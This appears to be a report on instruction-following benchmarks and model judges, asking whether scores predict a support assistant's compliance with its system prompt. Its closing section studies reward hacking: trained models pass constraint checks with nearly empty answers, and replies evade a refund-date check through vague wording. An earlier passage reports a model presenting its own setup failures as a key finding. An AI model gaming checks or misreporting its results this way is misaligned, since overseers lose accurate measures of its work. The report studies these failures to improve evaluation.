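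Model judges can be too lenient or too strict. *UDHRBench* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on whether answers respected human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged compliant answers, while ChatGPT did the opposite. Fanar missed about fourteen violations for every wrong flag with one prompt, and about five when the prompt included examples. These ratios depend partly on how many violations the data contained, but the drop suggests that examples can make a judge stricter.

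Newer judges also differ in how strict they are. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 to decide whether a model's summary of a long session had kept the user's rules. The two judges agreed on 88.8% of 269 cases, with a kappa of 0.681. Sonnet 5 marked the rule as dropped in 19% of cases, and Sol did so in 24%. Without human labels, we can't tell which judge was more accurate.

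### Preference for a judge's own answers

A judge may be especially lenient towards its own answers. Pombal and colleagues measured this by dividing a judge's rate of false passes on its own answers by its rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, even if the judge is lenient towards all answers.

On IFEval's constraints, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant for only two. The larger of those two ratios was Qwen3-235B's, at 1.30. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but the estimate was so uncertain that GPT-5 could instead have favoured other models' answers.

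The effect was much larger on code. On LiveCodeBench, where unit tests determined which answers were correct, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed answers as those of unrelated models. Its best-written failures might be harder to detect, so the researchers compared answers of similar difficulty. The ratio fell but stayed well above 1 in most groups.

Some of this may come from a shared misunderstanding rather than favouritism. If GPT-5 misreads a programming problem when writing the code, it may misread it the same way when judging the code. Either way, the developer has a judge that misses the assistant's mistakes.

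Self-preference can also affect scores on more subjective criteria. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, GPT-5 gave its own answers about four extra points out of 100, after the researchers adjusted for its general leniency. The bias was comparatively small on criteria about instruction following and larger on those about communication.

Other studies have found mixed results on whether models are more lenient towards themselves or their own family. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), GPT, Grok and Gemini models looked for errors in their own and each other's answers. Their average F1 was 84.4 on their own answers and 83.4 on the others', so they were no worse at finding their own errors. In the study of phone agents, GPT-5-mini was more lenient towards agents from its own family in the simplest set-up, but Qwen2.5-VL-72B was not.

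For compliance with clear rules, self-preference therefore seems to be a smaller problem than missed violations in general. It still makes sense for the shop to choose a judge from a different family than its assistant, particularly when comparing two possible assistants, one of which is related to the judge. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was strongest when judges compared two answers directly. A majority vote among five judges from different families reduced self-preference without lowering accuracy, but didn't remove it.

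## What Super-NaturalInstructions, FollowBench and AlpacaEval measure

Researchers built Super-NaturalInstructions, FollowBench and AlpacaEval to measure how well models follow instructions, but only FollowBench checks whether an answer meets particular constraints. Super-NaturalInstructions measures how closely an answer matches a reference answer, and AlpacaEval measures how strongly a judge prefers it to another model's answer.

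| Benchmark | Test prompts | Grader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions (2022) | 15,310 inputs from 154 tasks | Code that compares the answer with a reference | Average overlap, from 0 to 100 |
| FollowBench (2023) | 820 instructions with one to five constraints | Code or GPT-4 | Two pass rates and a count of levels |
| AlpacaEval (2023) | 805 user requests | A GPT-4 judge that compares two answers | Win rate against a baseline model |

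The models first tested on these benchmarks are now obsolete, but their scores still help to show what each benchmark measures.

### Super-NaturalInstructions: overlap with a reference answer

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built *Super-NaturalInstructions* to test whether a model trained on some tasks could do others from written instructions. With 88 contributors, they collected 1,616 tasks of 76 types, such as classifying text, answering questions and correcting grammar. Each task has a definition of about 57 words on average, a few correct and incorrect examples, and a set of inputs with acceptable outputs.

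The researchers kept 154 tasks for testing, 119 of them in English, and took up to 100 inputs from each task. In the standard set-up, the model received the task's definition, two correct examples and a new input. An "instruction" in this benchmark explains a whole task, whereas the shop's system prompt adds rules to a task the model can already do.

The grader is ROUGE-L, a formula that compares the answer with the reference. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, even if other words come in between. Dividing the length of that sequence by the number of words in the answer gives the precision, and dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives the recall. The score combines the two:

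ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "Refunds take five working days" and the model answers "Refunds never take five working days". All five words of the reference appear in the answer in the same order, so recall is 5/5. The answer has six words, so precision is 5/6. The score is 2 × 0.833 × 1 / 1.833, or about 0.91, even though the answer contradicts the reference. "You'll get your money back within a week" is much closer in meaning but shares no words with the reference, so it scores zero.

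Wang and colleagues reported the average on a scale from 0 to 100. On the English tasks, their model, Tk-Instruct, scored 62.0 and OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 52.1. A model trained directly on the test tasks scored 74.3, which they treated as an estimate of the upper limit.

A model can score well above zero without following the instructions. A program that ignored the input and copied one example's output scored 28.5 on the English tasks and 50.3 on the 35 tasks in other languages, where InstructGPT scored 52.8.

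Crowdworkers also compared models' answers with the references. Across several models, the share of answers they rated at least as good as the reference had a correlation of 0.998 with the ROUGE-L score. But these were averages over many answers, for models that differed widely in ability. ROUGE-L, like noisy human ratings, can rank such models correctly while scoring many individual answers wrongly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it works badly for tasks such as error correction, where copying the input unchanged can earn a high score.

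In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024) tested ROUGE-L on individual answers. They chose 20 of the English test tasks, took 15 inputs from each and collected answers from several small models. Three people rated each answer's correctness from 1 to 3, and the researchers used the majority rating.

They then calculated pairwise accuracy, which is how often a method agrees with people that one of two answers is better or that the two are equally good. They compared ROUGE-L with GPT-4 as a judge and with BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how similar two texts are in meaning.

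| Method | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a reference answer | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| BERTScore | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 without a reference answer | 0.69 | 0.50 |

For short answers, ROUGE-L was nearly as good as GPT-4 with a reference. Most of these answers are labels or single words, so there are few ways to be right. A long answer can be right in many wordings, and the reference is only one of them. ROUGE-L's 0.48 on long answers is poor. People rated about 56% of pairs as equal on average across the English tasks, so a method that called every pair a tie might have done as well.

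ROUGE-L can give substantial credit to wrong answers even when they are short. In one task, the possible labels are "B entails A", "B contradicts A" and "B neutral A". Any wrong label shares two of its three words with the right one and earns about two-thirds of full marks. Doostmohammadi and colleagues point out that a model that was always wrong could therefore raise its average score.

A reference answer helped GPT-4 much more here than in the *HREF* experiments, probably because so many of these tasks have one right answer. Without a reference, GPT-4 was too lenient. When people gave an answer the lowest mark, GPT-4 agreed 88% of the time when it had a reference and 65% of the time when it didn't.

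GPT-4 also had trouble judging whether responses met explicit requirements. One task is to rephrase a question with as many changes as possible. When a model changed only "bring" to "take", GPT-4 often gave the response full marks for correctness. ROUGE-L can't detect this kind of violation either, because it doesn't take the instruction as input.

The shop's replies are long, so Doostmohammadi and colleagues' results are a good reason not to grade them by overlap with a reference reply. The citation rule is an exception because the clause number is a short answer with one correct value. Even there, an exact comparison is safer than ROUGE-L, which would give partial credit for "clause 5" when the right answer is "clause 4".

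### FollowBench: constraints added one at a time

FollowBench comes much closer to measuring compliance. Its 820 instructions are arranged in series of five levels, with one added constraint at the first level and five at the last. Code grades the tasks that have a definite answer. GPT-4 grades the open-ended ones, which make up nearly half, using a prompt with which its grades matched those of experts 88% of the time.

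Jiang and colleagues calculate three scores:

- The hard satisfaction rate is the prompt-level pass rate.
- The soft satisfaction rate is the constraint-level pass rate.
- The number of consistent satisfaction levels is how many levels in a row, starting from the first, a model passes completely, averaged over all the series.

Suppose two prompts have three constraints each. One answer meets all three and the other meets two. The hard rate is 1/2, or 50%, and the soft rate is 5/6, or 83%. On the third score, a model that passes levels 1, 2 and 4 of a series but fails levels 3 and 5 gets 2, because its success at level 4 came after a failure.

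The 2023 results for four of the 13 models were:

| Model | Hard rate, one constraint | Hard rate, five constraints | Soft rate, five constraints | Consistent levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.7% | 61.9% | 72.3% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3% | 53.2% | 67.1% | 2.9 |
| Vicuna 13B | 71.2% | 34.0% | 53.6% | 2.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 59.9% | 37.9% | 53.2% | 2.1 |

The number of constraints affects which model looks better. Vicuna was 11 points ahead of Llama 2 with one constraint and four points behind with five. An average over all levels would hide this reversal. The shop's system prompt has five rules, so the shop would have had more reason to look at the results with five constraints than with one. However, each level has only 164 prompts, so a gap of four points could be due to chance.

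Jiang and colleagues conclude from the last column that even the best models could follow only about three constraints. But the average of 3.3 probably reflects many scattered failures, some at level 1, more than a fixed capacity for constraints. If three were a firm limit, a model that failed at one level of a series should nearly always fail at the higher levels too, but GPT-4 Turbo did so only 42.2% of the time.

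FollowBench also uses "constraint" more broadly than the shop would. Its content, style and format constraints resemble rules in a system prompt, such as a limit of 20 words for each explanation in a table. Its "situation" constraints add background to a question, sometimes a maths or coding problem, so a model can lose marks for faulty reasoning. Its "example" constraints add misleading examples to the prompt and test whether the model still answers in the right pattern. The overall score averages six categories, so these two make up a third of it. A developer interested in format rules will learn more from the format results than from the overall score.

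### AlpacaEval: a judge's preference

AlpacaEval's 805 prompts represent what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early Stanford chatbot. As Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, the tested model and a fixed baseline model both answer every prompt. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares the two answers, in random order, and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. If the judge gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three prompts, the win rate is 60%.

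AlpacaEval's pairwise comparison, like any other, doesn't record whether either answer met a constraint. Suppose a prompt limits the answer to 120 words, and the two models write 150 and 180 words. The judge's probabilities of preferring each answer still add up to 1, just as they would if both answers complied.

For example, a model compared with itself has a win rate of 50% by design, whether it meets all the constraints in the prompts or none of them.

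The win rate also depends on the baseline. The first version of AlpacaEval compared models with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, and GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 97.7%. When GPT-4 Turbo became the baseline, its own win rate became 50%. A constraint-level pass rate doesn't depend on a baseline, because each answer either meets a constraint or doesn't.

Following an instruction can even lower the win rate. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise as possible while still including all the necessary information, its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell to 22.9%. The judge assessed both sets of answers as responses to the original requests, so the model got no credit for being brief. The shop's 120-word limit could have the same effect on its assistant. Dubois and colleagues introduced a correction for length, but the corrected score still measures preference.

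Jiang and colleagues compared several models' results on AlpacaEval and FollowBench:

| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | FollowBench consistent levels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97.7% | 3.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 92.7% | 2.1 |
| WizardLM 13B | 89.2% | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.3% | 2.9 |

GPT-4 Turbo ranked first on both benchmarks, but GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked last of these four on AlpacaEval and second on FollowBench. A developer who chose between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 by win rate would have picked the model that followed fewer constraints. Some of the disagreement may come from the prompts, since FollowBench's are more demanding. Tatsu Lab, the Stanford group behind AlpacaEval, warns on its *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* that the benchmark uses mainly simple instructions and isn't a comprehensive test of ability.

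AlpacaEval is still a reasonable way to estimate which model people would generally prefer, because its rankings correlate closely with human votes. But a win rate of 90% doesn't mean that a model followed 90% of its instructions.

### What researchers use now

FollowBench is still in use; Yoon and colleagues reported scores on it in October 2026. IFBench, which checks constraints with code, has become more prominent. Its creator, the research institute Ai2 (2026), reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis includes IFBench in an index of models' overall capability. For constraints that code can't check, newer benchmarks give a model judge a rubric written by experts.

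One of these is AdvancedIF, which He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, developed at Meta with the data company Surge AI. Experts wrote all 1,645 prompts and their rubrics, which contain up to 20 criteria each. The prompts fall into three groups:

| What the prompts test | Prompts | Average criteria | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex requests in one message | 402 | 7.4 | 1.0 |
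| Instructions and details from earlier turns | 736 | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| Rules in a system prompt | 507 | 9.8 | 11.2 |

The third group most resembles the shop's assistant. In an example from Surge AI (2025), the system prompt describes a fitness coach who must put safety first, use at most two emojis and never use exclamation marks. The user mentions a torn knee ligament, then asks for an exercise and meal plan to "look ripped" for a wedding in two months. The model's response has to account for the injury and follow the rules on tone and format.

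The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives the whole conversation, the final answer and all the criteria in one call, and marks each criterion yes or no. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion, so the score is a prompt-level pass rate. In one of the paper's examples, an answer recommending hikes would fail only because its headings were bold but not italicised and underlined.

He and colleagues published these scores for models with extended reasoning switched on:

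| Model | One message | Earlier turns | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 73.9% | 72.8% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 73.3% | 67.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 67.1% | 59.5% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.9% | 61.8% | 53.8% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.1% | 57.1% | 59.4% | 62.9% |

Scores have since risen. LLM Stats' *AdvancedIF* page, which collects published results, listed Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 at 85.0% in June 2026.

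All five models in the table did worst, or nearly worst, on system prompts. This may be partly because the rubrics for system prompts are longer, which gives an answer more ways to fail. The average combines all the groups, but Yoon and colleagues used only the complex requests in one message, so the 41.1% they report for Qwen3-4B should be compared with the first column, not the last.

AdvancedIF's experts kept a prompt only if a model had failed to follow its instructions in the final turn, which makes the test harder than a random sample of conversations. This helps distinguish between good models, but it means the scores don't measure how often models comply in ordinary use. GPT-5's score of 72.8%, for example, doesn't show that it breaks a system prompt in more than a quarter of all conversations.

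Judge errors add further uncertainty. o3-mini's verdicts had an F1 score of 0.723 against human labels, and requiring an answer to meet every criterion can magnify its mistakes. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of the criteria that an answer meets, and its errors were independent, it would reject about 18% of flawless answers to prompts with ten criteria, because 0.98^10 ≈ 0.82. False passes raise the tested model's score instead, and the F1 score alone doesn't show which kind of error is more common.

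The same model can score very differently on a code-checked benchmark and a rubric-based one. He et al. measured Llama 4 Maverick at 89.9% on IFEval, averaging strict and loose scoring, but at 51.4% on AdvancedIF and 42.4% on AdvancedIF's system prompts. The benchmarks differ in their prompts, graders and number of constraints, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

Other recent benchmarks use longer rubrics or longer conversations. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) introduces a public set of 75 prompts with 1,559 expert-written criteria, or about 21 per prompt. *ComplexIF* (November 2026) combines several constraints with several turns. *MTAC-IFBench* tests coding agents over many turns. For most models, the rate of meeting every constraint fell to zero after six turns. The agents met all the functional requirements more often than they met all the constraints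 on how to write the software, so testing only the finished program would have missed many violations.

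## Do benchmark scores predict compliance in a specific product?

The evidence suggests that benchmark scores can rule out weak models but are a poor way to choose between two good ones. A shop that picks the highest-scoring model for its support assistant may not get the one that follows the shop's own instructions most often.

### How the assistant differs from a benchmark

Super-NaturalInstructions, FollowBench and AlpacaEval all differ from the shop's assistant in several ways:

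| | Shop's assistant | Super-NaturalInstructions | FollowBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | The same five every time | One definition per task | One to five constraints, which vary | Whatever the user asked for |
| Prompt | System prompt, order record and policy document | Short definition, two examples and an input | One message | One message |
| Earlier turns | Often | None | None | None |
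| Tools | Possibly a refund system | None | None | None |
| Users | Customers with a problem | Researchers and contributors | Researchers | People trying out a chatbot |
| Cost of a violation | Depends on the rule | Not measured | Equal for every constraint | Not measured |

FollowBench has word limits much like the shop's length rule, so its results give some indication of how well a model will follow that rule. Nothing in the three benchmarks closely resembles the apology rule. The shop's rules may also conflict with a model's default behavior more often than a benchmark's rules do. In Harness-IF, Claude Opus 4.7's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost disappeared on rules that conflicted with the models' defaults.

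Moving the rules into a system prompt can reverse a ranking. On AdvancedIF, Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-4.1 by about four points on single messages and five on instructions from earlier turns, but lost by almost six on system prompts. Claude Sonnet 4's average was still slightly higher, so a team choosing by the average would have picked the model that was worse at following system prompts. The layout of an instruction can also affect rankings. GPT-5.5 ranked first on LIFT-Bench's tasks with an outline but fifth on those without one.

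A conversation gives a model more chances to break a rule than a single reply does. The assistant may decline to promise a refund date in its first reply but give in when the customer asks for the third time, which a test of single replies can't detect. Customers waiting for a refund also have more reason to push for a date than people writing benchmark prompts do. If the assistant can issue refunds, it can also break a rule through a change it makes in the shop's database, even when its written reply is good.

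Some violations also cost far more than others. Suppose a promised refund date costs the shop $20 on average, in staff time and compensation, and an overlong reply costs 50 cents. Over 1,000 replies, two models might break these two rules as follows:

| | Overlong replies | Refund dates promised | Total violations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 5 | 45 | $120 |
| Model B | 10 | 20 | 30 | $405 |

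Model B has the better constraint-level pass rate, but its violations cost the shop more than three times as much.

### The best case for transfer

The best-known evidence that benchmark scores transfer to other settings comes from AlpacaEval, which uses an automatic judge to score models' answers to a fixed set of 805 prompts. Dubois and colleagues compared its length-corrected scores for 38 models with results from Chatbot Arena, a website where a very large number of visitors have typed their own requests, read answers from two anonymous models and voted for the better one. The two rankings put the models in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.98 (0.94 without the length correction).

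Benchmark results should also carry over to a specific product to some extent, because following instructions depends partly on general abilities, such as keeping track of several requirements at once. A model that lacks these abilities will do badly almost anywhere. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, came first on both AlpacaEval and FollowBench, which are very different benchmarks. If the shop were choosing between a leading model and one small enough to run on a phone, the right choice would score higher on nearly any benchmark.

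Benchmark results should carry over to a product most reliably when the two share a constraint. The models that Purpura and colleagues tested almost always returned valid JSON, so the shop can expect few problems with its JSON rule from comparable models. The models' overall scores would be less useful, because they combine JSON results with results for rules that the shop doesn't have.

### What a correlation of 0.98 leaves open

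The 0.98 is a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. If n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings, the formula (without ties) is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose a benchmark ranks 38 models exactly as voters do, except that it reverses the order of the top five. Those five models are out of place by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, so the sum of d² is 40 and the correlation is 1 − 240 / 54,834, or 0.996. That is higher than AlpacaEval's correlation, yet a developer who used the benchmark to choose the best model would pick the one voters ranked fifth.

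The correlation stays high because the models vary so widely in ability. Any sensible test would rank most of them in roughly the right order, which raises the correlation but doesn't make the test better at distinguishing models of similar ability.

Among models that are close together, rankings can disagree badly. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-made data, publishes scores on the open version of GDPval, a benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations, and on its own extended, held-out version:

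| Model | Open version | Mercor's version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |

The model that ranks last on the open version ranks first on the other, and the correlation between the two versions is −0.2. With only five models, this could easily be chance. The vendor also owns the leaderboard, and the scores don't show whether the models had seen the open tasks in training or the new tasks require different skills. Still, the five models score within eight points of each other on the open version, and developers often have to choose between models that close.

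Small differences in score can also arise by chance. If two models each have a true pass rate of about 95% on prompts like IFEval's and fail independently, their scores on its 541 prompts will differ by more than 2.6 points about one time in 20. A one-point lead is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better.

Chatbot Arena's voters don't know the shop's rules, and many would presumably prefer a reply that promised a refund date. Even a perfect correlation with their votes wouldn't be evidence about compliance with the shop's system prompt, which neither the judge nor the voters have seen.

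### Ten versions of the same prompt

A score may not even transfer to slightly different versions of the benchmark's own prompts. Dong and colleagues tested this by having a model write nine variations on each of IFEval's 541 prompts:

- Three reword the prompt without changing what it asks for.
- Three add another constraint, which is compatible with the original ones and which the checking code ignores.
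- Three change a value in a constraint, so that "at least 400 words" might become "around 450 words". If the constraint has no value to change, as with JSON, they change the task instead.

A model then screened the new prompts for errors, using the code that would check the answers. The researchers tested 46 models and gave credit for a group of ten prompts only if the model passed all ten. The strongest model and the two with the largest drops in their groups (open and proprietary) scored as follows:

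| Model | Original prompt | All ten prompts | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

The widely quoted 61.8% drop is a relative figure for a very small model, equal to about 36 percentage points. GPT-5 had the smallest drop.

These drops are better understood as a measure of consistency, because they exaggerate the harm done by changing the prompt. Passing ten prompts is harder than passing one, even if all ten are equally easy. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, independently of the others, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. It did better than that, presumably because a model that passes one prompt in a group is likely to pass the rest.

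The results for each type of change are more useful to a developer. GPT-5 passed the original prompt and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases. The rate was 88.7% with changed values or tasks and 86.5% with added constraints. Adding a constraint therefore caused more failures than rewording the prompt, even though the code didn't check whether the model followed the added constraint. So a pass rate measured with one or two constraints may be too high for an assistant that must follow five.

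Dong and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that resembles an ordinary product change. They took 48 IFEval prompts that specify a word count and varied the number from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. For Qwen3-8B, raising a limit from 600 to 610 words could make many answers fail. A model's success with one word limit therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will handle the shop's limit of 120.

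Requiring models to succeed on all ten prompts also changed some rankings. Gemma 3 27B rose from 17th of the 26 open models on the original prompts to seventh on all ten. But the best open model and the best proprietary model kept their places, roughly as expected from the argument about correlation.

### Right once and right every time

Much stronger models have the same problem with consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in 136 families of four slightly different versions. Each model answered every prompt six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 times out of 16.

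| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 grows from 6.6 points to 29.4. Most of this growth is arithmetic, as it was with the ten IFEval prompts, but it still matters to a business that handles thousands of similar messages. On a single try, Opus 5.5 fails 8.8% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra 2.2%, so Opus 5.5 makes four times as many mistakes.

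About half of the points the average model lost on the stricter measure came from prompts it failed on all six tries, and the rest came from prompts it sometimes got right. A developer who runs each test prompt once will find the consistent failures but miss many of the occasional ones.

Testing one message of each kind isn't enough either. Among the 12 best models, failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. In 61% to 85% of the families where a model failed any prompt, it failed only one. An assistant that handles the shop's test message about a late refund may still fail on another that differs only in the item ordered.

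A product may also run a model on different settings from those used to rank it. The scores above come from high reasoning effort, a setting that costs more and lets a model reason at length before it answers. On low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the stricter measure fell by at least 18 points, while the older GPT-6 Astra's fell by only 2.5, from 83.4% to about 81%, which put the older model more than six points ahead. If the shop chose GPT-6.2 Astra for its leaderboard rank and then lowered the effort to save money, it could end up with the less consistent model.

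None of these percentages estimates how the shop's assistant would perform. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed, and they used no system prompt, tools or earlier turns. More than half of the prompts include an image, and visual perception errors account for about 73% of the wrong answers. On the text-only prompt families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the stricter measure. That range is more relevant to an assistant that only reads text, although few of those prompts test compliance with instructions.

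### Tests based on one organisation's work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It has also compared models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. The October 2026 round had 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

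*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric's criteria on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In this report's terms, the constraint-level pass rate was 65% and the prompt-level pass rate was zero.

One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows why weighting all criteria equally can mislead. In a pilot experiment, it set the output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader who trusted that finding would be worse off than one who had no report, but a simple average counts the mistake the same as any other failed criterion.

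The two models were also close on the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164, so the overall scores would have misled someone choosing a model to write code. Mantell and Stewart give Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166, which suggests the two-point gap is no larger than the index's own revisions.

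In November, Epoch tested newer versions of both models. They again roughly tied on the index, but they no longer tied on Epoch's real-work tasks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on those tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although none of the six models tested met the employee standard.

Adding the results from *Humanity's First Exam* makes it still harder to say which model is better:

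| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Epoch's benchmark index | Roughly tied |
| Epoch's own work tasks | 17 points behind |
| Short, easy prompts, single try | 4 points ahead |
| Short, easy prompts, correct on all 16 | 19 points ahead |

A shop choosing between these two models could find a respectable test that favors either one. Its work isn't much like counting mugs or planning research, so it can't tell from either result which model is less likely to promise a refund date.

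Epoch's 17-point gap may be partly luck. If the November round also had about 11 equally weighted tasks, the gap could come from just two tasks on which one model did almost perfectly and the other almost completely failed. The results are evidence that general scores can fail to predict performance in a particular job, but they are only indirect evidence about compliance because the tasks measure the quality of the work as a whole.

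Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark scores don't match performance in real work. Developers sometimes train models for a benchmark, as happened with IFEval's constraint types. Benchmarks also tend to compare new models with older ones, so a model with a record score may still not be good enough for a human employer. Finally, benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade. This is especially true of IFEval, which leaves out rules like the shop's apology rule.

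### Building a closer test

Some researchers have responded by building tests for a single use. In *PACIFIC*, Dreyfuss, Abu Nassar and colleagues (2025) did this for coding assistants. They argue that existing benchmarks don't adequately measure whether a model can follow instructions about code and work out what the code does without running it.

Each PACIFIC problem gives the model a number or a piece of text and a chain of operations to apply to it. One operation finds the next perfect square, so 4 becomes 9. Another moves each letter back by one, so "IBM" becomes "HAL". The model has to give the result of every step, and a program compares its answers with the output of the real code. Dreyfuss and colleagues generated 15 benchmarks of 99 problems each, with chains of 3 to 15 operations, and tested six models.

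A high score on PACIFIC would predict compliance with the apology rule no better than a high score on AlpacaEval. PACIFIC's method of generating problems is more useful to the shop than its scores. Changing one number, the random seed, produces a new set of problems of similar difficulty, so a developer can replace a test that has leaked into a model's training data. The shop could similarly vary the item, the dates and the order record in its test messages, as long as it updates the correct verdict for each reply to match. This would also help it find isolated failures like those Kelly and colleagues observed among closely related prompts.

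None of the studies discussed in this section compares benchmark scores with how often a live product's replies follow its system prompt. Epoch's comparison comes closest, but its tasks are staff work and its rubrics measure quality. To test directly whether benchmark scores predict compliance, researchers would need to run several models of similar ability in the same product, measure how well each follows the product's rules, and check whether the benchmark ranks the models in the same order.

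The shop can run a small version of that study by giving both candidates its system prompt and the same 200 customer messages, with the settings it plans to use. If pass rates are around 75% and failures are independent, the gap would have to be about eight or nine percentage points for luck to be an unlikely explanation. Comparing the two models message by message can usually detect a smaller difference, because some messages are hard for both. If the model with the higher benchmark score does clearly worse on the shop's messages, the shop should choose the other one.

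## What happens when models are optimised to score well

A grader that is accurate on ordinary answers can still mislead a developer who keeps changing the product to raise its score. Suppose 20 of the shop's 200 replies promise a refund date. A search for dates catches 16 of them and misses four that use phrases like "before the weekend". If the search doesn't wrongly fail any other replies, it is right about 98% of them all and reports a pass rate of 92%, when the true rate is 90%.

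The shop then adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant not to name a day or a number of days. If the assistant makes the same 20 promises but words them all vaguely, the check will report a pass rate of 100%. True compliance will still be 90%, because the shop has selected for violations that the code can't detect.

### Luck and unusual answers

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which comes from Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, describes several forms of the law.

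In the regressional form, the score and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so part of the top scorer's lead is probably due to error. If ten versions of the shop's prompt all had a true pass rate of 75%, and their results on 200 messages varied independently, the best of them would score about 80% on average. A shop that kept that version would measure an improvement of about five points, but its true pass rate would still be 75%.

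In the extremal form of Goodhart's law, optimisation produces answers unlike those on which the score and the goal were correlated. The vague refund promises are a mild example. Testing a grader on typical answers is unlikely to reveal this problem, because the answers that expose it are rare until optimisation selects for them.

Reinforcement learning selects for high scores much more strongly than a person rewording a prompt does. The model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. Reward hacking is when the model learns to score higher without doing what the score was meant to measure.

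### Training against code

Yoon and colleagues ran leading models on IFBench and had three model judges rate how well each answer responded to the request. Models that met more constraints tended to give worse answers, although all of them answered well when the constraints were removed. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a nearly empty answer that passed because it contained exactly five numbers.

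Some of this decline may be unavoidable because the judges rated each answer against the request alone. For example, an answer with every Nth word in French will look odd to a judge that wasn't given the rule.

The training experiments are stronger evidence. The researchers trained five set-ups of small open models on 95,373 prompts, each with one to five constraints. Code checked each answer against its prompt's constraints, and the reward was the share that the answer met. On IFBench, the average prompt-level pass rate rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

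Some of the new answers were useless. One trained model replied "config" when asked to explain a Python function without repeating any word more than five times. When asked to define four musical terms in a list with unusual bullet marks, it listed the terms with the right marks but didn't define them.

Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where training turned a fail into a pass. It also fell by 1.26 points on prompts the models had already passed before training, so training had changed how they answered in general.

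### CALIF, a correction for empty answers

Yoon and colleagues' correction, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), starts from a rule of probability:

p(answer | request, constraints) ∝ p(constraints | answer, request) × p(answer | request)

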